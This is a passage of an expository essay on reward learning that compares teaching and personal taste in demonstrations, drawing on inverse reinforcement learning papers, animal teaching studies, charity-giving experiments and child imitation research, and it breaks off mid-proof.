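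More recent work is about how to choose environments. Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, start by watching an expert in each available environment in turn. After roughly estimating her rewards, they choose whichever environment would add most to what they know. In their experiments, this method needed up to five times fewer demonstrations than the alternatives to learn rewards that worked equally well across the environments.

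### Why the guarantees require a literal demonstrator

All of these results require the person to have the same reward function in every environment, apart from any task reward the observer already knows. They also require her to pursue it well, or with mistakes of a known kind. C meets these conditions, but B doesn't if the reward function covers only the physical task, because changing the environment can also change what her actions teach.

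B's feelings about grass stay the same, but to an observer who takes her to be literal, she seems to value it differently in different places. Crossing grass is worth 3 units to her if it is the only surface the learner doesn't know about, 1.5 if he also doesn't know about the gravel and she can't get to it, and nothing if he already knows that both are fine.

Changing the context sometimes lets the observer notice that something is wrong. With two-step detours, B crosses both surfaces when the gravel is open, so a literal observer must conclude that grass is worth more than 2 units to her. When the gravel closes, she stays on the pavement, so grass must be worth less than 2. No fixed value for grass fits both. Cao and colleagues do not discuss teaching, but their finding that there may be no common reward function suggests that such a failure gives the observer reason to doubt that B is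 a literal demonstrator with fixed tastes. He can't conclude that she is teaching, because a change of mood or a wrong guess about her temperature could cause the same mismatch.

He gets no such warning from the longer grass route. A liking of 3 units fits B perfectly at every length, so more lengths would only make him more confident in the wrong answer.

Choosing the most informative environments doesn't necessarily help either. Suppose the observer is unsure only about how much she likes grass. The selection rule that Villin and colleagues use would then favor detours of about 3 steps, because he learns most about her liking from her choice when she is about equally likely to choose either way. But B and C act alike there. The rule selects environments that reveal more about the reward function, and these may not be the ones where teaching and taste lead to different behavior. Villin and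 colleagues extend their guarantees to people who act less than optimally, but with an added error proportional to how far they fall short. The error could therefore be large for a teacher who gives up a lot of reward.

Even research on teaching often assumes that people are literal. In *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning*, Larian, Lin and colleagues (2026) study which environments and kinds of feedback best convey a reward function to a machine. With only five pieces of feedback, demonstrations narrowed the possible rewards more than comparisons between paths did, but comparisons narrowed them more when feedback was unlimited. Their system chooses the lessons, but it still models the person as a literal demonstrator who makes occasional mistakes.

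In principle, an observer can fix the problem by adding the learner's belief to both the state and B's reward function, which then stays the same in every environment. The results about several environments could then apply to her again, but the observer would have to know how each action changes the learner's belief, just as he has to know where each step takes her. Amin and colleagues suggest something close to this. They note that the cooperative game of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, in which the person can teach, considers only one environment, and they propose combining it with their own work on several tasks.

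### When the tests mislead

The gravel and the van distinguish teaching from taste only if a teacher adjusts her lesson to the new setting, and real teachers may not. Someone who has shown twenty newcomers that the lawn is fine may keep giving the same demonstration after the gravel arrives. Ho and colleagues acknowledge in *Communication in Action* that planning around another person's reasoning takes a lot of computation. They don't claim to know what shortcuts people take, but repeating a rehearsed routine would be an obvious one.

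The gravel test is therefore more convincing when the woman steps on the gravel than when she doesn't. Suppose 60% of teachers would step on it and the other 40% would stick to their usual demonstration, while 10% of people who like grass would step on it for reasons of their own. Stepping on the gravel is then 6 times as probable for a teacher as for someone who likes grass, but staying off it is only 2.25 times as probable for someone who likes grass as for a teacher.

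Tastes can also vary with the setting. Arora and Doshi point out that people drive differently before, during and after a freeway merge, and that researchers may need a different reward function for each stage. C might love grass but avoid it when gravel is nearby, because she hates getting stones in her shoes. If an observer allows her a completely new reward function in each environment, he can explain anything she does as taste, and watching her in several environments no longer narrows the possibilities.

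He therefore has to limit how much her tastes can change. One way, used in *Meta Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Maximum Reward Sharing for Human Motion Analysis* (2017), is to give each person a baseline reward function, let the rewards for each task vary around it, and penalize explanations that move too far from it. The right size for the penalty depends on how changeable people's tastes are. Rewards that change over time pose a similar problem. According to *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025), existing methods either restrict the form of the change or require the observer to know how many different sets of rewards there are.

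The observer also has to know what the teacher thinks the learner might believe. B has no reason to step on the gravel if she thinks the learner already knows it is harmless. The woman walking to the library won't curve away from the van if she doesn't realize anyone might think she wants ice cream. In these cases, a teacher will look like someone who prefers grass or the direct route.

What the learner can perceive also matters. *Teaching Inverse Reinforcement Learners via Features and Demonstrations* (Haug, Tschiatschek and Singla, 2018) gives an example with five squares in a row, worth −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1 from left to right. The learner can see only whether someone is on the middle square. The best behavior is to go to the right-hand end and move back and forth between the last two squares, which earns an average of 0.75 per step. To this learner, moving back and forth between the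 first two squares looks the same, but copying that would earn him an average of −0.75.

The teacher can protect the learner from the worst outcome by moving between the middle square and the one to its right. She averages only 0.25, but if the learner mistakes right for left, he will average −0.25. An observer who could see all five squares, and assumed the learner could too, would probably conclude that she likes the middle square.

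## What changing the audience reveals

B has no reason to prefer the grass once her learner has gone home, but C does. An observer can therefore tell them apart by watching how each woman walks when she thinks she is alone, without adding gravel or moving an ice cream van.

### Four kinds of audience

In the version of the lawn example with equal routes and no careless mistakes, after one crossing in front of a learner, the observer assigned a probability of 40% each to B and C, and 20% to A, who is indifferent to grass and isn't teaching. B's next action depends on who she thinks is watching.

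| Who is watching | B (teaches) | C (likes grass) |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | Crosses half the time | Always crosses |
| Someone who already knows the grass is fine | Crosses half the time | Always crosses |
| Someone who doesn't know | Always crosses | Always crosses |
| Nobody, but she thinks a learner is there | Always crosses | Always crosses |

When B is alone, she acts like A. She would make three unobserved crossings in a row only one time in eight, while C would always make them, so three such crossings favor C over B by 8 to 1. The observer should then assign a probability of about 84% to C, 11% to B and 5% to A.

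A single unobserved walk on the pavement is strong evidence for B over C. If C strays onto the pavement once in 50 walks, B is 25 times as likely as C to take such a walk. The walk doesn't help the observer choose between A and B, who act alike whenever there is nothing to teach.

The test also works when people make mistakes and the grass route is longer. With κ at 5 and a temperature of 1, the teacher crosses the grass 75% of the time in front of an undecided learner, 28% of the time in front of one who is already 99% sure, and 27% of the time when she is alone. The woman who gets 2.08 units from the feel of grass crosses 75% of the time in all three cases. About six walks taken alone are typically enough to favor the right explanation by 20 to 1. An observer who only varied the length of the detour would need about 1,400 walks.

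B adjusts her behavior only for an audience she believes is there, so if a learner watches from a window without her knowledge, she walks as if she were alone. The observer must also stay out of sight, because a robot standing in the kitchen is an audience for the cook. Indirect evidence might work better, such as a water meter's record of how long the cook runs the tap when nobody else is home.

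Testing her when she wrongly believes a learner is there is useful because he can't react. A real learner might nod, ask a question or stand in her way on the pavement, and any of these could change her route. If she crosses just as often when she only believes a learner is there, his reactions can't be the reason she crosses.

Royka, Schouwstra and colleagues put 78 participants in this position in *I Know You Know I'm Signaling*. Participants scored points by moving a robot's arm over buttons in the top half of a screen. When an alarm sounded, they had to alert a partner, who could supposedly see the arm but not the buttons or the alarm. The experimenters led participants to believe the partner was another person online, and gave them no feedback from the partner during the game.

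During alarms, people spent about 2.2 seconds more of each ten-second interval in the bottom half of the screen, which had no buttons, and they made more wasteful movements. Although they were sending an alert rather than teaching a task, the result shows that people will exaggerate for an imagined audience.

### Teaching in meerkats and ants

Biologists can't ask animals what they intend, so they identify teaching by comparing behavior with and without an audience. *Is there teaching in nonhuman animals?* (Caro and Hauser, 1992) gives the standard definition. An animal is teaching if it changes its behavior only when a naive observer is present, the change leaves it worse off or at least brings it no immediate benefit, and the observer learns something faster or more efficiently as a result.

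The first requirement excludes animals that others merely learn from. Leadbeater, Raine and Chittka (2006), in *Social Learning*, give the example of young songbirds, which learn their songs by listening to adult males. The adults aren't teaching, because they would sing anyway. In the terms used here, they are literal demonstrators.

Caro and Hauser's definition of teaching is stricter than the formula with κ in one way, because it requires that the observer actually learn. A woman who crosses the lawn for a learner who has fallen asleep is still a pedagogic demonstrator, but she would not count as a teacher under their definition.

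Meerkats eat scorpions and other prey that can injure a young pup. Adults usually kill or disable prey before giving it to young pups. They often remove a scorpion's sting, according to the University of Cambridge's *Wild meerkats school their young*. As the pups grow, the adults bring them more live prey. This takes time and effort because an adult has to watch the pup handle the prey and retrieve whatever escapes.

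The adults give live prey even to younger pups that regularly lose it. If they were only saving themselves the work of killing the prey, we would expect them to give live prey only to pups that can kill it.

Thornton and McAuliffe (2006), in *Teaching in Wild Meerkats*, tested what adult meerkats respond to by playing recordings of pups' begging calls, which change with age. Adults in groups with young pups began to bring live prey that the pups couldn't handle when they heard the calls of old pups. Adults in groups with old pups brought dead prey when they heard the calls of young ones. The pups were really there, but the recordings misled the adults about what the pups could do. Thornton and McAuliffe conclude that practice with live prey speeds up the pups' learning.

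The ant *Temnothorax albipennis* has a far smaller brain than a meerkat, but it also meets most or all of the requirements. An ant that knows the way to food may lead a nestmate there in a tandem run. The follower often stops to walk in loops, probably to learn landmarks, and the leader waits until the follower taps it with its antennae. *Teaching in tandem-running ants* (Franks and Richardson, 2006) found that signals between the two ants control both the speed and the course of the run.

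A leader ant would reach the food about four times faster without a follower, but the follower finds it sooner with a leader. Live Science's *Ant School* reports that followers took an average of 201 seconds to find food with a leader and 310 seconds without one. It also describes leaders that carried a nestmate to the food on their backs, which was three times faster than a tandem run. The carried ants didn't learn the way, possibly because they were upside down and facing backward. So if leaders only needed to get another ant to the food, carrying it would be quicker.

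Two later studies by Basari and colleagues tracked ants returning alone from a tandem run to a new nest. Basari, Sendova-Franks and colleagues (2025) found that most former leaders walked fairly straight when there were few landmarks, but that most made loops when there were many. They suggest that the leaders were updating their own knowledge of the route. Slow, winding movement is therefore not always for a follower's benefit, and a fair comparison between accompanied and solitary ants has to use the same surroundings.

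The other study, *Follower ants in a tandem pair are not always naïve*, reports that some followers in an Australian species went straight to the feeding trees after experimenters removed their leaders. These ants apparently knew the way already. The leaders may have been showing them a new feeding spot on a familiar tree, in which case the followers were still naive about that spot. An observer therefore has to decide what the lesson might be about before saying that the audience is ignorant.

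### Function without intent

A pedagogic demonstrator acts on an idea of what the learner believes, but meerkats and ants may not. Caro and Hauser argue that an animal can teach without attributing mental states to its pupil, or even being sensitive to the pupil's changing skills, because natural selection could still favor such guidance. A meerkat needs only a rule such as "bring live prey when the pups' calls sound old".

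The playback experiment fits this simple rule, but it doesn't rule out intent. A person who heard a recording of an adult's voice might also misjudge how much a child in the next room understood. Similarly, Richardson says in the University of Bristol's 2006 *Nature* paper that a leader ant carries on if an experimenter removes its follower and taps the leader with a hair at least twice a second. The leader responds to the tapping whether or not another ant is learning, but a human guide might also keep walking if she heard footsteps behind her.

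A better test is to change what the pupil needs to learn. A meerkat that wants pups to know things should help them with an unfamiliar task as well as with scorpions. When Thornton and Malapert (2009) trained meerkats to get food from an apparatus, the trained animals were more likely to block approaching young meerkats than approaching older ones. Their help with scorpions therefore looks more like a specialized response to begging calls than a general wish to inform pups.

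Researchers also disagree about how much the word "teaching" should cover. Franks and Richardson add the requirement that information pass both ways between teacher and pupil. Leadbeater and colleagues reply that someone can teach without feedback, though probably less well. They also argue that a leading ant tells its follower where something is, as a person might tell a friend where to find a good restaurant. They would reserve "teaching" for skills, concepts, rules and strategies. By that standard, a woman who shows that a particular lawn is open is telling rather than teaching. The formula with κ covers both telling and teaching, because in each case the demonstrator acts to raise someone's belief in the truth.

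In *Teaching can teach us a lot*, Thornton and McAuliffe (2012) answer critics who think Caro and Hauser's definition is too restrictive. *How to learn about teaching* (2015) attributes these disputes largely to differences in definitions and theoretical assumptions between fields.

An observer who only wants to know what an animal likes may only need to know what function its behavior serves. An ant leading a tandem run goes much faster without a follower, so its slow pace during the run isn't due to a preference for walking slowly. The observer can conclude this without knowing whether the ant intends anything. Intent matters when the observer has to predict what a demonstrator will do in a new situation, because a fixed response may not adapt to a new lesson.

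### How learners use signs of intent

Human learners pay attention to whether a demonstration is meant for them. In *Beyond Rational Imitation*, Király, Csibra and Gergely (2013) studied why infants sometimes copy an odd way of doing something when an easier way would work. In this line of research, an adult lights a lamp by touching it with her forehead, although she could use her hand.

The 14-month-olds in the study copied the odd action when the demonstrator had communicated with them, but not when they merely happened to see it. The infants were present in both cases, so the difference was whether the adult treated them as an audience. Király and colleagues argue that infants take a communicated action as something worth learning, even if they can't see why anyone would do it that way.

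In a second experiment, infants copied a communicated action only if they could interpret it as a means to a goal. This counts against two other explanations, that infants simply watch more closely when someone addresses them or that they copy that person to be friendly. Either should have led them to copy other actions too.

Adults also consider what a person knew when she acted. Bohn and Frank (2025), in *Pragmatics as Social Inference About Intentional Action*, showed people a cartoon animal standing between two tables. One table held a single object, and the other held an identical object and a different one. The animal turned to the table with two objects and asked for something by an unfamiliar name. If it had wanted the kind of object on both tables, it could have been clearer by turning to the table with only that object, so it probably wanted the different one.

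People chose the different object 67% of the time when the animal could see both tables, 51% when a barrier hid the other table, and 45% when the object there appeared only after the animal had turned. Only 40 people took part, and the evidence that the 67% was better than guessing was modest. In three further experiments, people chose the different object 74% to 80% of the time when the turn was intentional and 53% to 64% when it wasn't. Similarly, the woman's crossing of the lawn is better evidence of teaching if she could have taken another route and knew that someone was watching.

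### Letting people avoid the audience

Economists face a similar problem when they ask why people give to charity. Someone who gives to a fundraiser at her door may enjoy giving, or she may dislike refusing in person. DellaVigna, List and Malmendier (2012), in *Testing for Altruism and Social Pressure in Charitable Giving*, separated these motives by letting people avoid the fundraiser.

In one experiment, fundraisers went to 7,668 households near Chicago to collect for either a well-liked local children's hospital or an out-of-state charity that few people knew. Some households got no warning. Others found a flyer on the door the day before with the hour of the visit, and some of these flyers also had a box to tick if people didn't want to be disturbed. The flyer should lead people who enjoy giving to make sure they are home, and people who give only under pressure to stay away or tick the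 box.

Without a flyer, about 41% of households opened the door. In relative terms, the plain flyer lowered this share by about a tenth, and the flyer with a box lowered it by about a quarter, including households that ticked the box. The plain flyer hardly changed how many people gave, perhaps because keen givers stayed in while reluctant ones went out. With the box, giving fell by 28% for the hospital and 40% for the other charity. Nearly all of the fall was in gifts of $10 or less, the gifts people would most likely make to escape an awkward moment.

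The evidence for the hospital is weaker than these percentages suggest. In the raw figures, giving to the hospital was higher with the box (7.9% of households) than without a flyer (6.8%). A drop appeared only after DellaVigna and colleagues adjusted for which fundraiser visited and on what day, which they had to do because they didn't run every version on every day. Even then, the drop was not statistically significant for the hospital alone, though it was for the two charities together.

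Only one household sent money by mail or online, though anyone who wanted to give but disliked talking to strangers could have done so. DellaVigna and colleagues estimate that refusing a fundraiser was as unpleasant as losing about $3.80 when he was collecting for the hospital and $1.40 when he was collecting for the other charity. They also consider whether people gave to appear generous. This explanation would fit if avoiding a fundraiser looked less selfish than refusing him. But about a tenth of the households given the option ticked the box, where the fundraiser and perhaps the neighbors could see it.

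The same method would work on the lawn. Suppose a notice says a newcomer will be sitting by the lawn between three and four o'clock. If B wants to teach, she should walk then. A woman who crosses only because she feels that onlookers expect it should choose another hour, and C has no reason to prefer any particular time. But a woman who crosses to impress people would also come between three and four, so a walk at that time shows that the walker wants an audience, but not whether she wants to teach or impress.

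### Why the audience's knowledge has to vary

People tend to see an odd movement as communication when an observer is present, but someone may also act differently in front of an audience to win approval, protect their reputation, avoid embarrassment or show that they belong to a group. A cook who washes her hands for a minute in front of guests but for 20 seconds when alone may be teaching, or she may want her guests to think she is clean.

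The observer therefore has to vary whether the audience knows that raw chicken is dangerous, which matters to a cook who is teaching, and whether they know what the cook is like, which matters to a cook concerned about her reputation. The table adds a cook who is simply self-conscious and washes longer whenever someone is looking.

| Who is watching | Teaching cook | Cook who wants to seem clean | Self-conscious cook |
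|---|---|---|---|
| Her sister, a chef | Ordinary wash | Ordinary wash | Long wash |
| Her nephew, who knows her well but has never cooked poultry | Long wash | Ordinary wash | Long wash |
| A visiting chef she has never met | Ordinary wash | Long wash | Long wash |
| A new lodger who has never cooked | Long wash | Long wash | Long wash |

Watching the cook in front of the nephew or the visiting chef is more useful than comparing how she washes alone and in front of the lodger, because all three women would wash for longer in front of the lodger. Suppose, as before, that a cook with a reason to wash for a minute does so 80% of the time and one without a reason does so 5% of the time. A long wash in front of the nephew is then 16 times as probable if she is teaching as if she wants to seem clean, and an ordinary wash in front of the visiting chef is 4.75 times as probable if she is teaching.

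These predictions assume that the cook judges her audience correctly. If she thinks the visiting chef trained only in pastry, she may teach him about chicken. The predictions also assume that her sister's opinion of her is settled, but some people never stop trying to look good to their families.

Biologists have also had to rule out reputation as an explanation. Adult pied babblers, birds that raise their young in groups, make a purring call when they feed nestlings, and the young later follow this call to food or away from danger. Raihani and Ridley (2008) considered whether adults call to advertise their help to the rest of the group. If so, the calling rate should stay about the same while the young are in the nest, but it rose as the nestlings got older. The adults also started calling about a week before the nestlings began to beg in response, so they weren't calling just to make feeding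 easier.

Experiments with people have not always separated these possibilities. In the colored-tile experiment by Ho and colleagues, the Show group had a partner who didn't know which colors were safe, and the Do group had no partner. A third group, with a partner who already knew the safe colors, would have shown how much of the looping came from simply having a partner.

### When the audience cannot be changed

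An observer often sees someone act for only one kind of audience. When someone records demonstrations to train a robot, every recording is for a robot that doesn't know the lawn, and B and C both cross the lawn every time. The observer could ask the demonstrator for another recording, meant for a robot that already knows the lawn. But she may reasonably wonder why anyone would want it, and assume the robot still has something to learn. If a household robot records all day, she may never believe she is unobserved.

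He can also miss an imagined audience, as when a teacher rehearses tomorrow's lesson on an empty lawn. Suppose B imagines a learner on 40% of her solitary walks and crosses the grass each time she does. She then crosses on 70% of all her solitary walks, so three unobserved crossings favor C by about 3 to 1 instead of 8 to 1. If B always imagines a learner, the crossings favor neither woman.

A learner may also arrive after B has left. Each crossing wears down the grass a little, and newcomers who saw a path would know that other people walk there. If B has this in mind, she has a reason to cross even when she is certain nobody is watching.

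## What repeated demonstrations reveal

An observer who can't remove the audience may still see the same woman cross the lawn several times. How much this helps him depends on whether she has a new learner each time or the same one.

### Five learners or one

In the version with equal routes and no careless mistakes, the observer again starts undecided between A, who is indifferent to grass; B, who teaches; and C, who likes grass. The observer then sees five crossings in a row.

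| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of five crossings, with a new learner each time | 1/32 | 1 | 1 |
| Observer's probability afterward | 0.015 | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| Chance of five crossings, with one learner who remembers | 1/32 | 1/16 | 1 |
| Observer's probability afterward | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.91 |

With five newcomers, the observer can nearly rule out chance, but B and C stay tied.

With one learner, the first crossing makes him certain that the grass is allowed. B then has nothing left to teach him, so she is equally likely to take either route, and the chance that she crosses on all four remaining walks is 1 in 16. C crosses every time. The five crossings therefore favor C over B by 16 to 1.

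When people make mistakes, the change is more gradual. The next table uses the longer grass route, a temperature of 1 and a κ of 5. It assumes that the teacher thinks about one walk at a time, and that she has crossed on every earlier walk.

| Walk | Learner's belief beforehand | Teacher crosses | Woman who likes grass crosses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 75% | 75% |
| 2 | 85% | 45% | 75% |
| 3 | 97% | 30% | 75% |
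| 4 | 99.5% | 28% | 75% |
| 5 | 99.9% | 27% | 75% |

By the fifth walk, she is back to the rate of a literal walker. The woman who likes grass is about 31 times as likely to make five crossings in a row.

The order of the walks, as well as the number of crossings, helps an observer tell whether a woman is teaching or likes grass. Suppose she crosses twice and takes the pavement twice. If she likes grass, every order is equally probable, but if she is teaching, she tends to cross early. Two crossings followed by two pavement walks are 4.4 times as probable if she is teaching as if she likes grass. Two pavement walks followed by two crossings are 1.5 times as probable if she likes grass.

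In general, then, a teacher's exaggeration should fade as the learner's belief settles, and return when she has a new learner or something new to teach, such as the strip of gravel.

People who record ten demonstrations for a robot may not know what sort of learner it is, and what they assume affects what the tenth recording means. Someone who thinks the robot remembers everything might make two careful recordings and then take the shortest route. Someone who has heard that these programs need many good examples might make all ten equally clear, as if each were for a new learner.

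### How human teachers adjust

The most direct evidence that exaggeration fades comes from parents. *The Sound of Teaching Music* (Tominaga, 2023) describes a study by Fukuyama and colleagues in which caregivers showed infants how to stack and fit four nesting cups. The caregivers stopped exaggerating once an infant succeeded, or when an infant plainly lacked the motor skills for the task.

The formula with κ predicts both, because in both cases another exaggerated demonstration would teach the infant nothing. Fading therefore doesn't prove that a lesson worked, since the teacher may have given up.

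The caregivers' behavior also suggests that watching what the learner does is a better test than counting walks. B should stop going out of her way if he starts crossing the grass himself, and carry on if he keeps to the pavement. C has no reason to change her route in response to his.

Teachers also exaggerate selectively. In Tominaga's experiments, expert pianists emphasized articulation (how smoothly or sharply they joined the notes) when a novice had not played it as written. When teaching loudness, they exaggerated the contrast between loud and soft. A pianist who just enjoyed a crisp staccato would presumably play that way whatever mistakes the student made.

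*A Hierarchical Bayesian Model of Adaptive Teaching* (Chen, Palacci and colleagues, 2024) reports two online experiments, with 312 adults, that tested this kind of adjustment. Teachers chose examples to suit what learners already knew, and changed them in response to feedback. Learners gave more feedback when the examples didn't match their knowledge. On the lawn, a learner can prolong B's teaching by looking puzzled or end it by nodding, so an observer who can't see the learner's face may have trouble predicting when the exaggeration will stop.

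Okazaki, Muraoka and Osu (2019), in *Teacher-learner interaction quantifies scaffolding behaviour in imitation learning*, looked for fading in the movements themselves. They studied 14 pairs of people using the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which players move a stack of disks between three rods. In each pair, one person learned the solution and then demonstrated it ten times without speaking, while the other copied each move on a second puzzle. The person who had copied the moves then had to solve the puzzle alone.

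Sensors tracked both people's hands. Okazaki and colleagues fitted a model that predicted each hand's position from the movements of both hands over the previous second. Sideways movement showed which rod a person was reaching for, and up-and-down movement showed the timing.

The teacher's influence on the learner's sideways movement was weaker in the last five trials than in the first five (p = 0.036). The two hands also increasingly moved together in a way that neither person's earlier movements explained, which suggests that learners had begun anticipating the next move. Teachers also waited for learners to finish picking up or stacking a disk. The more closely a teacher's timing followed the learner's, the faster the learner solved the puzzle on their first try alone (correlation −0.77).

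This is good evidence that teachers monitor learners but weaker evidence that they gradually reduce their help. Okazaki and colleagues note that the teacher's influence could have fallen because teachers helped less or because learners depended on them less. If the learner was improving, a teacher who moved identically in all ten trials might produce the same result. They also concede that their method can't distinguish intending to teach from helping someone keep up. Each teacher had only one learner, so the experiment couldn't show whether any exaggeration that teachers dropped would return with a new learner.

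The colored-tile experiment can't settle this either. Ho and colleagues had each person play one round with each of the eight reward functions, so every round involved a new lesson and the model predicts no fading from one round to the next. A design like that of Sumers and colleagues (2023) would be more suitable. In each of ten trials, a learner collected objects he thought were valuable, and a teacher who had watched then responded with a demonstration or in words. Learners initially chose more or less at random, with an average score of −0.09. To test for fading, one could compare the demonstrations that follow good and bad choices, then replace the learner halfway through.

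### What changes from one demonstration to the next

So far the woman has repeated the same action. When demonstrations differ, an observer can also learn which parts matter. *Children's imitation of causal action sequences* (Buchsbaum, Gopnik and colleagues, 2011) tested whether preschoolers do this, and whether it matters to them that the adult is teaching.

In the first experiment, 81 children watched an adult try to make a toy play music. She said she didn't know how it worked. She then performed five sequences of three actions, such as knocking on the toy, stretching it and rolling it, and did each sequence twice. The researchers controlled the music remotely, so they could decide which sequences seemed to work.

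One group saw the sequence ABC produce music three times. Another saw ABC, DBC and EBC each produce music, so only the first action varied. Both groups also saw two sequences that ended in C but didn't contain BC, neither of which produced music. If the music plays whatever the first action is, that action is probably unnecessary.

Buchsbaum and colleagues formalized this with Bayes' rule. Their model's starting probabilities favor explanations with few causes, and longer sequences over shorter ones, on the assumption that adults don't usually do things for no reason. In a simpler example, where ABC and DBC both produce music, the fitted model most often chooses BC (34% of the time), although nobody has demonstrated it on its own. It chooses each full sequence 28% of the time and C alone 9%.

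Each child got one turn with the toy. When the adult had always used ABC, 20 of 27 copied all three actions and only one did just B and C. When the first action had varied, 10 copied a full successful sequence and seven did just B and C. A third group saw the same varied actions, but every sequence produced music, including those without B. None of them did just B and C, and eight did only C. The children who shortened the sequence to B and C were therefore not just confused by the variety.

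In the second experiment, 27 other children saw the demonstrations with the varying first action. This time the adult said she knew the toy and would show them how it worked.

| What the child did | Adult who didn't know the toy | Adult who knew it and was teaching |
|---|---|---|
| A full successful sequence | 10 | 14 |
| Just the last two actions | 7 | 0 |
| Something else | 10 | 13 |

The children apparently reasoned that a teacher who knew the toy would have left out the first action if it didn't matter. Suppose a child thinks the toy is equally likely to need two actions or three. He also thinks that if it needs only two, there is an 80% chance that a knowledgeable teacher would show the short version at least once. After seeing only long versions, he should be 83% sure that the toy needs three. An adult who is just experimenting might perform three actions every time for no particular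 reason, so her demonstrations wouldn't change his mind in this way.

Buchsbaum and colleagues modeled the teacher with the older of the two teaching formulas, the one without κ. With the settings from the first experiment, the model's predictions for the second had a correlation of 0.99 with the children's choices. But that figure covers only a handful of response types, and nearly half of the children in the teaching group did something else. The adult's knowledge and her intention to teach also changed together, so the experiment doesn't show which made the children copy more.

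In *Children, but not capuchins, rationally integrate social and physical information*, Buchsbaum, Tecwyn and colleagues later gave a task with two actions to 39 children aged three to five and 21 capuchin monkeys. Only the children combined social and physical information when deciding what to copy.

A robot that watched the cook on several evenings could use the same reasoning. Suppose she starts by rolling up her sleeves one evening, moving the salad another and wiping the tap on a third, but always soaps her hands for a full minute. If she is only making dinner, the opening steps are probably incidental. If she is teaching, the robot should give them more weight, because she could have skipped them but always did one. Perhaps she wants it to learn that some preparation always comes first.

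But soaping for a minute in every demonstration fits both the teaching cook and the fussy one. Comparing the demonstrations shows the robot what matters to her, but not why. Variation in the other steps may be a slight sign of teaching, because someone who wants a learner to see that a step is optional has a reason to vary it on purpose, like the teacher who picks varied even numbers. A fussy cook has no such reason, though she may vary her routine anyway.

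### When a liking fades and a lesson doesn't

Behavior can also fade because people get tired of things they like. Suppose a woman enjoys the feel of grass, but the pleasure is worth 2.08 units on her first walk of the afternoon, 0.78 on the second and 0.17 on the third. She crosses the grass 75%, 45% and 30% of the time, respectively. These are the same as the teacher's rates, so an observer who watches either woman walk in front of only one learner cannot tell whether she is teaching or getting tired of the grass.

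He can separate them by bringing in a new learner. The table shows how often each woman would cross after her rate has fallen.

| Who is watching, and when | Teacher | Woman who has had enough of grass |
|---|---|---|
| The same learner, the same afternoon | 27% | 27% |
| A new learner, the same afternoon | 75% | 27% |
| The same learner, a week later | 27% if he remembers | 75% if her appetite has returned |

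A teacher is about 2.8 times as likely to cross in front of the new learner as someone with a different goal. A single crossing could still be chance, so the observer would typically need to see demonstrations for about six new learners to favor the right explanation by 20 to 1.

The new learner should arrive soon, before the woman's appetite for the walk returns. New company might also make the walk more enjoyable. The observer could check this by bringing in someone who already knows the grass is fine.

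Replacing the learner with a newcomer also helps distinguish teaching from curiosity. A woman who crosses to find out whether the ground is wet will lose interest once she is sure, just as a teacher will once the learner is sure. But a newcomer's ignorance gives her no reason to check again, whereas it would give a teacher a reason to repeat the demonstration.

Habit causes the opposite problem. A teacher who has crossed in front of many newcomers may keep crossing after her current learner has understood. Suppose half of all teachers do this every time, while the other half go back to choosing either route. Five crossings in front of one learner then give A, B and C probabilities of about 0.02, 0.34 and 0.64. The evidence still favors C over B, but by less than 2 to 1 instead of 16 to 1. Starting from a different gate might interrupt the woman's habit without affecting a liking for grass,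 although some habits would survive the change.

A teacher may also have good reason to continue because learners forget. If she thinks that a week's gap lets the learner's belief that the grass is fine fall back to 60%, she will cross 69% of the time on her next walk. That is so close to 75% that an observer who saw her once a week would hardly notice any fading. Daily walks would make the difference easier to see, since the learner would have less time to forget.

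The teacher may also misjudge what the learner has understood. *When teaching breaks down* describes a simple task in which adults failed to teach naive learners but were highly confident that they had succeeded. Their examples suited the possibilities they had in mind but didn't address others that learners found plausible. A teacher like this will stop too early. She might cross the lawn once and think that was enough, while the learner wonders whether people may cross only on Sundays. An observer who saw that the learner was still unsure might wrongly conclude that she had never been teaching.

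She can also be too cautious. If she thinks the learner attributes much of her behavior to carelessness (a temperature of 3 instead of 1), she will expect each crossing to teach him less. She then crosses 46% of the time on her first walk and 35% on her fifth, after four crossings. This decline is easy to miss in a short record, so an observer who expected a sharp drop might think she has a mild, steady liking for grass.

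The observer also has to decide where one demonstration ends and the next begins. Repetition within a movement can make it look like a message, and a teacher may plan two loops over the grass as a single lesson because she thinks one would not be enough. If the observer splits the recording into two demonstrations and assumes that the learner was sure after the first loop, he will mistake the second loop for evidence of the teacher's preferences.

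## What a learner loses by choosing the wrong explanation

The harm from a wrong explanation depends on how the observer uses it. Suppose a robot has seen the woman cross the lawn once in front of a learner. As before, it assigns a 20% probability to A, who is indifferent to grass and isn't teaching, 40% to B, who teaches, and 40% to C, who likes grass. Now it has to choose a route for her when there is nobody to teach and the grass route takes one extra unit of effort. Crossing the grass is worth 3 units to C and nothing to A or B.

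If B was teaching and the robot concludes that she likes the grass, it sends her the long way and wastes one unit. If C does like the grass but the robot thinks she was teaching, it keeps her on the pavement and she misses out on 2 units. The second mistake loses twice as much, so the robot should choose the grass whenever the chance that a person likes it is above one third. At 40%, the expected gain from choosing the grass is 0.4 × 3 − 1 = 0.2 units, so the robot sends her over it even though she probably doesn't like it.

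A test that identified the correct explanation with certainty would let the robot choose the grass only when C is true. The expected gain would then be 0.4 × 2 = 0.8, so the test is worth up to 0.6 units per walk, or 60 units if the robot will plan a hundred walks. A test that could only pick out A, such as watching many more crossings in front of new learners, would be worth 0.2. The other 0.4 comes from telling B from C. Watching her walk alone once, with equally long routes, is worth 0.3, and watching three such walks is worth about 0.53.

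A robot that doesn't consider teaching leaves out B and gives C a probability of 67%. Here it makes the same choice as the robot that includes B, so the omission does no harm. But if the grass route took 1.5 extra units of effort, the robot that omits B would expect to gain 0.5 by choosing the grass, when it should expect to lose 0.3. Leaving out teaching changes the decision only when the extra effort is between 1.2 and 2 units.

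### Which assumption is safer

Milli and Dragan ask what a robot should assume when it doesn't know whether people are teaching. Their literal robot assumes everyone is literal, and their pedagogic robot assumes everyone is teaching the literal robot. They prove that a literal robot with a teacher does at least as well as a pedagogic robot with a literal person.

The proof covers any game in which the person and the robot receive the same payoff, written U(H, R) for a person H and a robot R. Let H₀ be the literal person and R₀ the robot that does best with her. The teacher, H₁, does at least as well with R₀ as the literal person would. The pedagogic robot, R₁, is the one that does best with the teacher. Then

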